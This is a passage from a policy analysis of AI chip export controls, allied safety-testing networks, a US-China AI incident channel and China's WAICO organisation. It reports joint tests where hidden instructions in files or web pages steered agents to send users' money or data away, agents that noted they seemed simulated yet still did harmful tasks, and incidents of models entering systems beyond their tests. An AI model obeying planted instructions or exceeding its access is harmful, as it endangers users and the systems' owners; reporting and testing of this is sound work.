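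South Korea has been less willing to stop its companies from taking an American firm's lost sales. In 2023, when China was about to restrict purchases from Micron, the United States reportedly asked the Korean government to discourage Samsung and SK Hynix from filling the gap. Korean officials said the decision was up to the companies. The United States now wants the same restraint from Dutch and Japanese toolmakers.

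### Chinese retaliation

China can harm allies in ways unrelated to lost sales. On 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch published their licensing rule for DUV machines, China announced export controls on gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use. When the Netherlands extended its licensing to two more ASML models in 2024, China's commerce ministry said it was "dissatisfied" and accused the United States of coercing other countries (South China Morning Post's *China blames US coercion*).

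Rare earths give China more leverage. These metals go into the strong magnets used in cars, weapons and precision machines, and China refines most of the world's supply. It restricted exports to Japan in 2010 during a dispute over a fishing boat. In October 2025 it announced rules that would have required a Chinese licence for some foreign-made goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. China had adapted the American method of extraterritorial control, and the rules could have applied to ASML's suppliers. China suspended them a month later under a truce with the United States.

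In the same months, China responded quickly to a Dutch decision about chips. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips based in Nijmegen. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and European carmakers began to run short of chips. The Dutch government suspended its order on Nexperia in November. The dispute was not about lithography, but it showed that an ally's car industry might suffer from a decision about chips.

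IO+ reports that under Chinese decrees issued in 2026, a foreign firm can be punished severely for dropping a contract to obey another country's sanctions. ASML could therefore break Chinese law by obeying an American ban on servicing. Governments therefore have to share the cost of both their toolmakers' lost sales and the damage China does to other industries in response, but the MATCH Act addresses neither.

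### Ways to share the burden

A common control list is the obvious starting point, and several allies already keep matching national lists outside the Wassenaar Arrangement. A common list prevents firms in one country from making sales that another country has barred, but it costs some countries more than others. Controls on lithography machines mostly reduce Dutch sales, while controls on etching tools reduce American and Japanese sales. Negotiators could spread the losses more evenly by controlling several kinds of equipment at once.

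Joint licensing would do more to make the embargo fair. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan could decide together on exports of both chipmaking tools and AI chips, perhaps by majority vote. The Dutch would then have a say over Nvidia's licences as well as ASML's. Washington would probably resist, since it alone now controls Nvidia's sales, but if it refused, the Dutch complaint about sovereignty would be harder to dismiss.

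Compensation should cover lost profit, not lost sales. ASML expects a gross margin of about 56 per cent, so losing a tenth of this year's revenue and replacing none of it would reduce its gross profit by about €2.5 billion. Losing all its Chinese sales would reduce it by about €5 billion. Governments have spent more than that on chip subsidies, though paying a highly profitable company would be unpopular. The Senate text mentions "positive incentives" for allies but sets aside no money for them.

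A purchase guarantee would be cheaper. Allied governments could promise to buy some of the machines ASML would have sold to China, but only if other demand fell short. Customers are waiting until 2028, so the promise might cost nothing for years. Members could also pool stocks of rare earths and other minerals so that China could not pressure one country at a time.

Waivers can prevent needless harm, as South Korea's factory exemption does, but each one makes the next harder to refuse. If ASML is allowed to service a machine at SMIC, Tokyo Electron will ask for the same permission. Waivers would cause less resentment if the members granted them under a shared rule and published the reasons.

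Threats have worked before. Under American pressure, the Dutch blocked ASML's first EUV sale to China in 2019 and restricted DUV machines in 2023. The United States has more leverage over ASML than it had over the European firms that defied it in the 1982 pipeline dispute, partly because ASML makes its light sources in San Diego. But the United States also depends on ASML, and could not punish it severely without harming the factories that make Nvidia's chips. Jetten pointed out in November that ASML's technology is one of the few for which both Americans and Chinese depend on Europe.

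### How long threats could hold a coalition together

The United States could probably sustain an equipment embargo for several years by threatening its allies. ASML cannot redesign its machines quickly, and the Dutch government is unlikely to risk its alliance with the United States over a tenth of one company's revenue. That may be enough for a plan like Amodei's, which needs an extra year or two.

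Over time, coercion gives allies a reason to reduce their dependence on American technology. After the United States tightened its controls on satellite parts in 1999, the European manufacturer Thales Alenia Space responded by marketing satellites without American parts and sold some to China. Removing all American technology from a lithography machine would be far harder, especially under the Senate text, but a slowdown lasting decades would give European companies time to try.

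A safety regime also needs kinds of help that are hard to secure with threats. The United States can forbid ASML to ship a large machine and detect a violation, but it cannot as easily make a Dutch customs officer inspect an unusual shipment closely or a Japanese laboratory report an embarrassing accident promptly. Governments do these things well when they think the rules serve their own interests. Resentment over restrictions on ASML could therefore weaken cooperation on testing and incident reports, even though neither depends on the sale of lithography machines.

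Allies would also want to know what their lost sales would achieve. The MATCH Act aims to protect American and allied military and technological advantages, but it does not require American AI developers to do anything about safety. If ASML gave up its Chinese business and American companies used the extra time to develop AI as fast as before, the Dutch would have lost revenue to extend the American lead without becoming much safer. The Dutch and Japanese governments could reasonably make their controls conditional on enforceable limits in the United States, such as the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei proposes.

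## Safety testing without China and incident warnings with it

Governments have made arrangements outside the export controls for testing models and warning of accidents. Nine countries and the European Union have tested AI models together since November 2024, without China. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a line for reporting AI incidents to each other. Neither arrangement limits what a developer may build, but together they give an early indication of which safety work a small group of friendly states can do alone and which needs China.

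### Which summit texts China signed

The joint testing grew out of a series of AI summits that Britain began at Bletchley Park in November 2023. China attended and signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that the most capable models might cause catastrophic harm. The next day a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, agreed with leading AI companies to test models before release.

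| Summit | Text | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | declaration on the risks of AI | signed | signed |
| Bletchley, November 2023 | statement on safety testing | not a party | joined |
| Seoul, May 2024 | leaders' declaration and statement on safety science | not a party | signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | ministers' statement | attended but did not sign | signed |
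| Paris, February 2025 | statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | signed | refused |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | declaration on the impact of AI | endorsed | endorsed |

China has signed the broad texts but not those that deal with testing. This was partly because the hosts limited the leaders' session at Seoul to a small group of mostly allied governments. A Chinese developer, Zhipu, did sign the companies' safety commitments at Seoul, so the idea of testing models for severe risks was not ruled out in China.

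China and the United States both supported the New Delhi declaration, but it contained only voluntary measures. Their signatures are therefore weak evidence that either country would accept rules with consequences.

### The network of institutes

The leaders agreed at Seoul to link their AI safety institutes, the government bodies that study and test advanced models. The network began work that November. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

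In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name omits "safety", and the members now describe their subject as the science of measurement.

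American officials also see the network as a way to compete with China. *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, says the American centre takes part to further practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". China seems unlikely to apply to join on those terms, and the United States seems unlikely to admit it. In February 2025, China set up its own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which brings together several universities and research institutes.

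So far the network has mostly produced advice. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists eight points of agreement, including that testers should decide a test's purpose before running it and report their methods fully enough for others to repeat it. The members completed their first guide in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide covers how to make results comparable and how to get a model's best performance. The second matters because a test that doesn't bring out a model's full abilities can make a dangerous model look harmless.

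This advice is public, so it could spread to testers in China, as some of Intelsat's technical choices spread to Soviet engineers.

### What the joint tests found

The members have published three joint tests.

| Date | Who led | What they examined |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | general knowledge, invented answers and several languages |
| February 2025 | Singapore, for the language part | safeguards in ten languages, and cybersecurity |
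| July 2025 | Singapore and the United Kingdom | AI agents that might leak data, commit fraud or hack computers |

For the second test, the institutes gave two open-weight models, France's Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, about 700 prompts in each language. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, but within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English results. In five languages, including Mandarin, a model sometimes began with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions. Australia repeated the Mandarin test independently. The members were evidently able to test models in Chinese without a Chinese institute.

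The third test was more ambitious because it covered agents, which can act on a request as well as answer it. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools such as email and banking. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were innocent, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or private data to a stranger. The agent passed if it refused the crime, or did the innocent task without obeying the hidden instruction.

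The better model passed about 46 per cent of the time on average, and the other 23 per cent. In the second test, which involved only conversation, the best results for some kinds of harm had been close to 99 per cent. The comparison is loose because the models and tasks were different. Refusing an innocent task also counted against an agent, so the low scores don't measure danger alone.

With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 46 per cent has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so most of the gaps between languages could be due to chance. The institutes also used two other models to grade the agents. One disagreed with human graders in about 23 per cent of cases and the other in about 28 per cent, usually because the models were too lenient. A few agents wrote that they seemed to be in a simulation but still carried out the harmful task.

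The cybersecurity part was mainly about how much the testers' choices affect the results. Institutes from the United Kingdom, the European Union and Australia ran the same two models on the same hacking exercises and varied the settings. One model did worse as they increased the randomness of its output, while the other hardly changed. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* also reports that the models ran into faults in the test computers on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed, so the scores may understate the models' abilities.

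These details would matter a great deal in any agreement with China. If the two governments promised not to release models that could carry out a certain kind of cyberattack, American and Chinese testers could examine the same model honestly and reach opposite answers because they used different settings. Each side would then suspect the other of cheating. The two countries would first have to agree on settings, number of attempts and scoring, which is the work the network has been doing.

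### What the network cannot do

The network has no power to make a company hand over a model or delay a release. Each institute gets whatever access its own government or the developers allow. The joint tests were designed to improve testing methods, and their reports omit which model got which score. If a test revealed a serious danger, each member would have to decide separately how to respond.

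American support has also been uneven. The United States helped lead the first joint test but took no part in the third. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, found no published exercise after the third. Some members have worked in pairs instead. Werner (2026), in *Korea and Singapore Test AI Agents for Data Leakage*, describes how those two countries tested whether agents leak data during routine work.

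Adan and colleagues used the reports of all three joint tests to compare what each institute had done. The institutes that led a test also ran the models and built the scoring tools. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third test, but Singapore ran them. The reports don't record Canada, a much richer country, running a model in any of the tests either. The automated graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and Kenya, which knew Kiswahili best, had no control over how the graders worked.

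This division of labour is acceptable among friendly countries that want to save effort. China would surely not accept translating and annotating while Singapore or Britain ran the models, and other members might not trust tests that China ran alone. A better method comes from the second joint test, in which Japan and Australia each reran part of the test on their own computers with nearly the same settings. Chinese and American institutes could do the same with an open-weight model and compare results without showing each other anything secret.

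The most important gap is that, without Chinese consent, the members can test a Chinese model only after its weights are public, when criminals can download it too.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, but they never held a second round of talks. When Trump visited Xi in Beijing in May 2026, AI guardrails and Nvidia's H200 chips were on the agenda, according to The Next Web. The leaders discussed an official dialogue but did not set one up.

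Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that Bessent afterwards announced the two countries' AI dialogue and said the United States had proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that could threaten national security. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, calls the September talks the first such dialogue, which is true only if we don't count the earlier Geneva talks.

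The leaders arrived at their Washington summit that week with different aims. Trump wrote on social media that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", according to Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026). Xi called for safeguards to keep AI under human control (The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026)). They still agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to create a channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

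The two governments published almost identical sentences about the dialogue but gave it different names. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference is harmless in a press release but would matter more in a rule about which incidents to report, because most people use "superintelligence" to mean something far beyond present AI.

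On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the dialogue mentioned only an exchange of views on risks and benefits, so China had not publicly agreed to the exchange on testing.

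Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent described their agreement on military AI in two ways, saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions" (AsiaOne). The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the second might cover only the order to start an attack. Neither version makes clear what a person has to do to be involved, and an officer who approves 50 targets in a minute adds little judgement. In November 2024 Biden and Xi had made a narrower but clearer agreement that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

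Trump told NBC that both leaders in Shenzhen thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he told the APEC summit, a meeting of Pacific governments, that he opposed strong regulation of AI. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

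### An alarm without a threshold

The incident channel is the most useful thing the two countries have agreed on, but they have published almost nothing about how it will work. In September, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that nobody knew which incidents would be serious enough to report. Nearly two months later, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) found that the governments still had not said who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert.

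Suppose AI agents escape from a test at a Chinese company and start breaking into the computers of American power companies. American officials would want to know within hours whether this was an accident or an attack. A call from Beijing would help, but only if the person who answered understood it and could reach the right people. The Americans would then want technical details, such as which computers the agents were running on, which China might be reluctant to share. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria and an understanding of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

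Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the two countries should name contact points, agree on how to classify incidents and settle emergency procedures. Sun thinks this is possible without much trust, because both countries only have to recognise that they are vulnerable. Officials could also rehearse with few resources by sending each other a fictional incident every few months and measuring how long a useful reply took.

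Communication lines between the United States and China have failed in past crises. In 1999, after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. In a crisis, a government may be unwilling to talk until its leaders have decided what to say. AI incidents may move too fast for that, so there is good reason to let technical staff share basic facts without waiting for political approval.

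A warning line between governments also leaves out the companies. Engineers at the developer or the victim are usually the first to learn of an event like the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and governments cannot warn each other until someone tells one of them. Each country therefore needs a domestic rule requiring its companies to report serious incidents quickly.

Even a well-informed government may prefer to keep quiet about an incident, because a warning mostly benefits the country that receives it. Suppose two countries each have one serious incident a year. A warning saves the other country $100 million and costs the sender $10 million in embarrassment and lost secrets. If they always warn each other, each gains $90 million a year. But a government that hides its incident saves $10 million, and it loses only if the other side finds out and withholds its next warning, worth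 $100 million. On average, a government therefore saves money by hiding an incident if the chance of discovery is below 10 per cent.

The channel should therefore work best for incidents that spread to other people's computers, since somebody will probably discover those anyway. It will do worse with near misses inside a laboratory, from which other developers could learn the most because nothing has yet gone badly wrong.

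A line between Washington and Beijing also leaves out other countries. EconoTimes reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI model being tested entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. Australia needed a warning, and China was not involved. The members of the testing network could agree to warn one another of such incidents without waiting for Washington and Beijing to settle their own procedures.

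### Chip controls and talks at the same time

The Shenzhen meeting offers a small test of whether an embargo prevents cooperation on safety. The United States tightened its rules on chips and rented computing on 16 November. China objected, but the leaders met three days later as planned and reached their understanding on military AI.

Similarly, the United States tightened its chip controls on 17 October 2023, and two weeks later China signed the Bletchley Declaration. In mid-November, Biden and Xi agreed to hold the talks that later took place in Geneva. These meetings suggest that chip controls do not make all cooperation on AI impossible.

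They are not strong evidence of more than that. China had invited the Pacific region's leaders to Shenzhen and had its own reasons to want the visit to go well, including tariffs. Neither country gave up anything it valued. In July 2024, by contrast, China was angry enough about American arms sales to Taiwan to suspend talks on nuclear arms control. Chip controls have not yet provoked that reaction, but they might if China had something more valuable to withhold.

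The embargo could also weaken the incident channel even if the channel formally stayed open. A Chinese accident report might reveal that a company had a more capable model than Washington thought, or was using smuggled chips. If American officials used such reports to justify new controls, the cost of sending a warning would rise. In the example above, raising that cost from $10 million to $50 million would make silence cheaper unless the chance of discovery was at least 50 per cent. The United States could reduce this problem by promising not to use incident reports in export decisions, but China would have to trust that promise.

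Bessent sees no contradiction in this. In the interview where he announced the military understanding, he also said that keeping the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. China can accept that attitude as long as it is only agreeing to answer calls, but it would be much less likely to show American testers an unreleased model on the same terms.

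### What to share with allies and what to share with China

Some testing is safer in a small group. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, testers need questions and answers that would be useful to a terrorist. They also have to keep this material from developers, who could train a model to do well on the test without making it safer. In an essay that UK AISI summarises, Canada's institute recommends publishing the purpose and method of a test but withholding dangerous datasets and details of how to bypass safeguards. Ten governments that trust one another fairly well can share such material. Adding a rival would give every member a reason to hold back its best tests.

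This reason for secrecy does not apply to the definition of a successful attack, the number of attempts or the form of a report, none of which is dangerous to reveal. Kyle Chan, quoted in EconoTimes, suggests that cooperation with China might start with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive. The network's guide would be a convenient place to begin, since it is already public and the two countries would have to discuss only the points on which they disagreed.

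An incident warning system needs China's participation. If AI agents are attacking foreign computers from a data centre in Guizhou, the Chinese government can shut them down and quickly establish whether anyone intended the attack, which institutes in London and Singapore cannot do. Resolving a military misunderstanding between the United States and China likewise requires both governments, and no third country's membership can substitute for either.

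The two kinds of work can also support each other. A useful warning has to describe what a model did and how capable it is, but the other country will learn little from that description unless both measure capability in roughly the same way. Useful warnings therefore require some common tests, even if the two countries never exchange the dangerous ones.

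## China's own proposals and the question of legitimacy

China has agreed to exchange warnings of AI incidents with the United States, but its larger proposals are aimed at other countries. Between 2023 and 2026 it went from issuing a statement of principles to setting up an international organisation with 38 founding members, most of them developing countries. A regime of allies without China would therefore have to compete with this organisation for the support of countries that make neither chips nor frontier models.

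### From principles to an organisation

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, a day after the United States tightened its chip controls. It calls for people to keep AI under their control and for governments to test systems according to their risk, and it supports talks within the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI. An allied club could accept these proposals. But the initiative also claims an equal right for every country to develop AI, and opposes exclusive groups and supply-chain barriers that hold other countries back. No government could accept those clauses while keeping the chip embargo.

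The July 2025 action plan, published in full by Xinhua as *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), has 13 points, only one of which is mainly about safety. That point calls for risk assessments, shared threat information, an emergency response mechanism and ways of tracing AI services to prevent misuse. Most of the others deal with infrastructure, data, open-source software, industrial use and training for developing countries. The plan sets no deadlines or penalties.

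Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the same conference, and 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with ten African and 12 Asian countries. *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, 2026) reports that eight more governments signed at the end of July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By November, China counted 38 founding members.

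### How WAICO would decide

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, writes that the agreement creates only two organs, a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat. The Council elects its chair with regard for "equitable geographical distribution". SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* reports that the Council can also admit observers, which would let a government follow the work without joining.

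Two thirds of the members must attend for the Council to decide anything. They try to reach consensus, and if they fail, two thirds of those present and voting can adopt a decision. With 38 members, the quorum is 26, and 18 of those 26 could carry a vote. China would need eight allies to block a decision at a meeting of 26, or 12 if all 38 members attended and voted.

So China has given up, at least on paper, the kind of veto that Russia uses in the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its influence will come instead from hosting the organisation and having by far the strongest AI industry among the members. The Soviet Union held a similar position in Intersputnik, where votes were also equal but only the Soviet Union had rockets.

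Equal votes also make it harder to attract the United States. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* cites the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining and failed to get the United States to join without weighted voting. China and the United States both belong to ITER, the fusion energy project, which weights votes and requires unanimity for many decisions.

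China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, making China the first country to do so (Xinhua, *Roundup*, 2026). Russia's government accepted it less than two weeks later and told its foreign ministry to notify China (Kazakov, *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*, 2026). On 9 November the Chinese foreign ministry was still describing the organisation as in preparation (Cao and Sun, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026), so it would be premature to treat WAICO as a working body.

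CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, also notes that little is known about how WAICO will be funded or what it will do. China could easily pay for most of it, but a secretariat that depends on one government's money would find it hard to criticise that government's companies.

### Safety duties and offers of access

WAICO's purpose is to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. None of this obliges a member to test a model, report an accident or stop a dangerous release. The Council might adopt such rules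 later, and shared standards would be a sensible place for them.

The offers of access are much more concrete. Xi promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union, and an AI weather-warning system called Mazu in 30 countries, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). China announced these pledges alongside WAICO, but they are not duties of WAICO's members. The training offer is also small, at a thousand places a year, or seven or eight per country if about 130 countries share them. Still, a government facing deadly floods may reasonably care more about better forecasts than about tests for misaligned AI.

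CEIAS suspects that WAICO mostly gathers work China was already doing with individual countries into one organisation, and observes that it treats safety largely as giving capabilities to states that lack them. This approach has some merit, because a country without trained engineers cannot examine the models its hospitals buy or quickly notice that someone is using AI to attack its power grid. But training that teaches people only to deploy AI won't help with either, and support for open-source models can make misuse easier if nobody tests the models before release.

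The United States, Britain, Japan, India and every member of the European Union stayed out of WAICO. Ludovika, a Hungarian university, attributes Europe's absence partly to its human-rights approach to AI regulation, which the statements about WAICO did not mention. China is the only member with a leading frontier developer or a chokepoint in the chip supply chain. WAICO therefore cannot regulate American frontier developers, but unlike the allied testing network, it includes the one government with authority over Chinese developers.

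### What China requires at home

China regulates AI more tightly than the United States in some respects. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion. More than 600 services had registered by late 2025.

Technical requirements published in February 2024 set out how companies should assess a service. The company prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks and tests the model on a sample of at least 1,000, and 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. It also prepares at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse 95 per cent of a random sample of at least 300. A third set, of questions the model should answer, is used to identify models that refuse everything.

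Much of this is censorship. The first group of risks is content that violates "core socialist values", and the rest includes discrimination, infringement of privacy and commercial wrongdoing. The pass marks are too loose for catastrophic dangers, since a model can answer 15 of 300 forbidden questions and still register. If all 15 were about making pathogens, the model would be very dangerous. The administrative system is the useful part. China already has a regulator that companies obey, a list of services and a practice of testing before release, so officials could add harder tests without inventing a new system.

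The rules also apply to services for the public in mainland China. They do not clearly cover the two cases that worry other countries most: models a company uses only internally, and weights it publishes for foreigners to download.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework comes closer to their worries. Its second version, from September 2025, covers loss of human control, misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and abuse of open-source models. Its advice to developers and users on reducing these dangers is not binding. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, call for AI risk monitoring and safety assessment in general terms and leave the details to later rules.

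In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, also signed commitments to form safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour and be more open about what they find. The commitments resemble those that Western companies and Zhipu made at Seoul, and nobody can punish a company for breaking either set. China's counterpart to the foreign safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, represents its members abroad but has no power to delay a model's release.

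### Similar rules without a treaty

Even without a signed agreement, such rules could probably fill a regime's role in setting ordinary safety standards. The European Union has required developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks since August 2025, and California has required large developers to publish their safety plans since January 2026. If China turned its framework into law, most of the world's leading developers would have to consider roughly the same dangers. Their governments would not need to trust one another, because each would be protecting its own citizens from its own companies.

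Incident reporting is another promising case. Since November 2025, Chinese rules have given companies one hour to report a serious cybersecurity incident affecting critical infrastructure, and four hours for serious incidents on most other networks. California gives AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Beijing might therefore learn of an escaped AI agent well before an American state regulator. But the Chinese rules were written for network failures and break-ins, so a near miss inside a laboratory might not count.

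Parallel rules work less well when a country's restraint mostly benefits foreigners. The Chinese government gains more from stopping a chatbot that embarrasses it in Shanghai than from stopping a model that helps a criminal in Manila, and open release wins Chinese companies users all over the world. A common rule could require China to limit open release in return for something, such as chips. Without a bargain, China would have to decide that it was in enough danger to limit release anyway. It might, since a terrorist could also use a pathogen made with a model's help against China.

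Similar domestic laws are almost useless for slowing frontier development unless each side can check the other. A government could announce a limit on training and quietly exempt its military laboratories. Even an honest government would suspect its rival of this, and either could repeal its law without notice.

### The case for wider consent

The legitimacy argument begins with who writes the rules. The United Nations' *治理人工智能，助力造福人类* (2024), the Chinese edition of a UN advisory body's final report, examined seven international AI initiatives from outside the UN. Only the seven G7 members had taken part in all of them, and 118 countries had taken part in none. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Economic Daily, likewise complains that governance is fragmented and that developing countries are seriously under-represented.

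The day after the WAICO signing, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in Shanghai that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative.

By his standard, neither group does very well. The countries in the allied testing network have about 1.2 billion people. China and nine other WAICO signatories (Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil, Russia, Ethiopia, Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and South Africa) have about 2.7 billion, a third of the world's population, but half of those people are Chinese. WAICO is also outside the United Nations, although the 2023 initiative supported creating an institution within it.

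Whether a small group needs other countries' consent depends on whom its rules bind. If the United States and Britain make their own laboratories test models for biological dangers, Indonesians gain some protection and lose very little, so they have little cause to complain that they weren't consulted. They have more cause when a rule determines what their country can buy. The American rule of November 2026 singles out five countries, including Indonesia and Brazil, which are both founding members of WAICO and had no vote on the rule.

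A club needs customs officers in places like Indonesia to look for smuggled chips. Suppose that policing resale properly costs a government $20 million a year and drives away $100 million of business. If the club has already denied the country good chips, the government loses $120 million by helping and gets nothing back. A reliable supply of chips worth more than $120 million to its economy would make helping worthwhile, whether or not the country had a say in writing the rule.

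A government may enforce a rule because it consented to it or because doing so serves its interests, so a club could secure cooperation by supplying chips, without offering a vote. But a vote gives the government some protection if the club later raises its demands or cuts the supply. Countries that have watched Washington change its chip rules several times in two years would have good reason to want that protection.

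### What the United Nations can offer

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two bodies that every country can use, and set out their terms in *Круг ведения и условия создания и функционирования Независимой международной научной группы* (2025). Both deal only with civilian AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity, with no more than two of the same nationality. It publishes a yearly summary of the evidence but may not tell governments what to do. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance lets governments discuss that evidence. The resolution scheduled its first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027.

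In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, though two Americans serve on the panel, alongside two Chinese experts. The panel can work without American approval, because it doesn't need any government's permission to collect published evidence. It will have more trouble with unreleased models, since only the companies developing them and the governments overseeing those companies know what the models can do.

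A trusted account of the evidence would still help. If the panel reported that certain open-weight models had given real help to people making pathogens, a WAICO member government could act on the finding without appearing to take orders from Washington.

### Three replies

Small groups have often made rules that others later adopted. In May 2019, 42 countries, mostly rich, endorsed AI principles written by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. A month later the G20, which includes China, Russia, Indonesia and South Africa, adopted principles based on them. This was easy because the principles were vague and countries gave up nothing by accepting them.

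Rules against money laundering are a harder test. The G7 founded the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to write them, and in 2000 the task force began publishing a blacklist of uncooperative countries. Countries on the list risked losing the confidence of foreign banks, and most changed their laws quickly. China became a member in 2007, and more than 200 jurisdictions have now committed to the standards. But in 2022 the task force reported that countries had done much better at passing laws than at making them work. An AI club that relied on threats could expect the same result, with countries banning the resale of chips but not inspecting warehouses to enforce the ban.

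Critics also point out that universal bodies are slow. The UN advisory body began work in October 2023, and the first Global Dialogue was scheduled for 33 months later. An American lead over China of about seven months could have appeared and disappeared several times in that period. China chose not to wait for universal membership, and WAICO went from proposal to signature in less than a year with about 15 per cent of the world's countries, which is rather good evidence for starting small.

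China's proposals also serve its interests, as its critics say. Removing supply-chain barriers would end the chip embargo, open-source AI brings users to Chinese models, and engineers who train in China may go home and order Chinese systems. These interests are a reason to read the offers carefully, but Pakistan and Ethiopia can see them too and may still want the deal. A more awkward problem for the legitimacy argument is that several WAICO members, such as Belarus and Cuba, do not let their citizens choose their government, so their signatures are little evidence of what their citizens want.

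### Whether the world is dividing into blocs

If WAICO and the American-led groups were rival blocs, few countries would work with both sides. Quite a few do.

| Country | Arrangement with China | Arrangement with the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | founding member of WAICO | fellow member of the Global Partnership on AI |
| Serbia | founding member of WAICO | fellow member of the Global Partnership on AI |
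| Georgia | signed the WAICO agreement in July 2026 | signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in 2024, as the United States did |
| Kazakhstan | founding member of WAICO | agreed in 2025 to buy up to $2 billion of Nvidia chips |
| India | fellow member of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization | joined Pax Silica in 2026 |
| United Arab Emirates | fellow member of BRICS | joined Pax Silica in 2026 |

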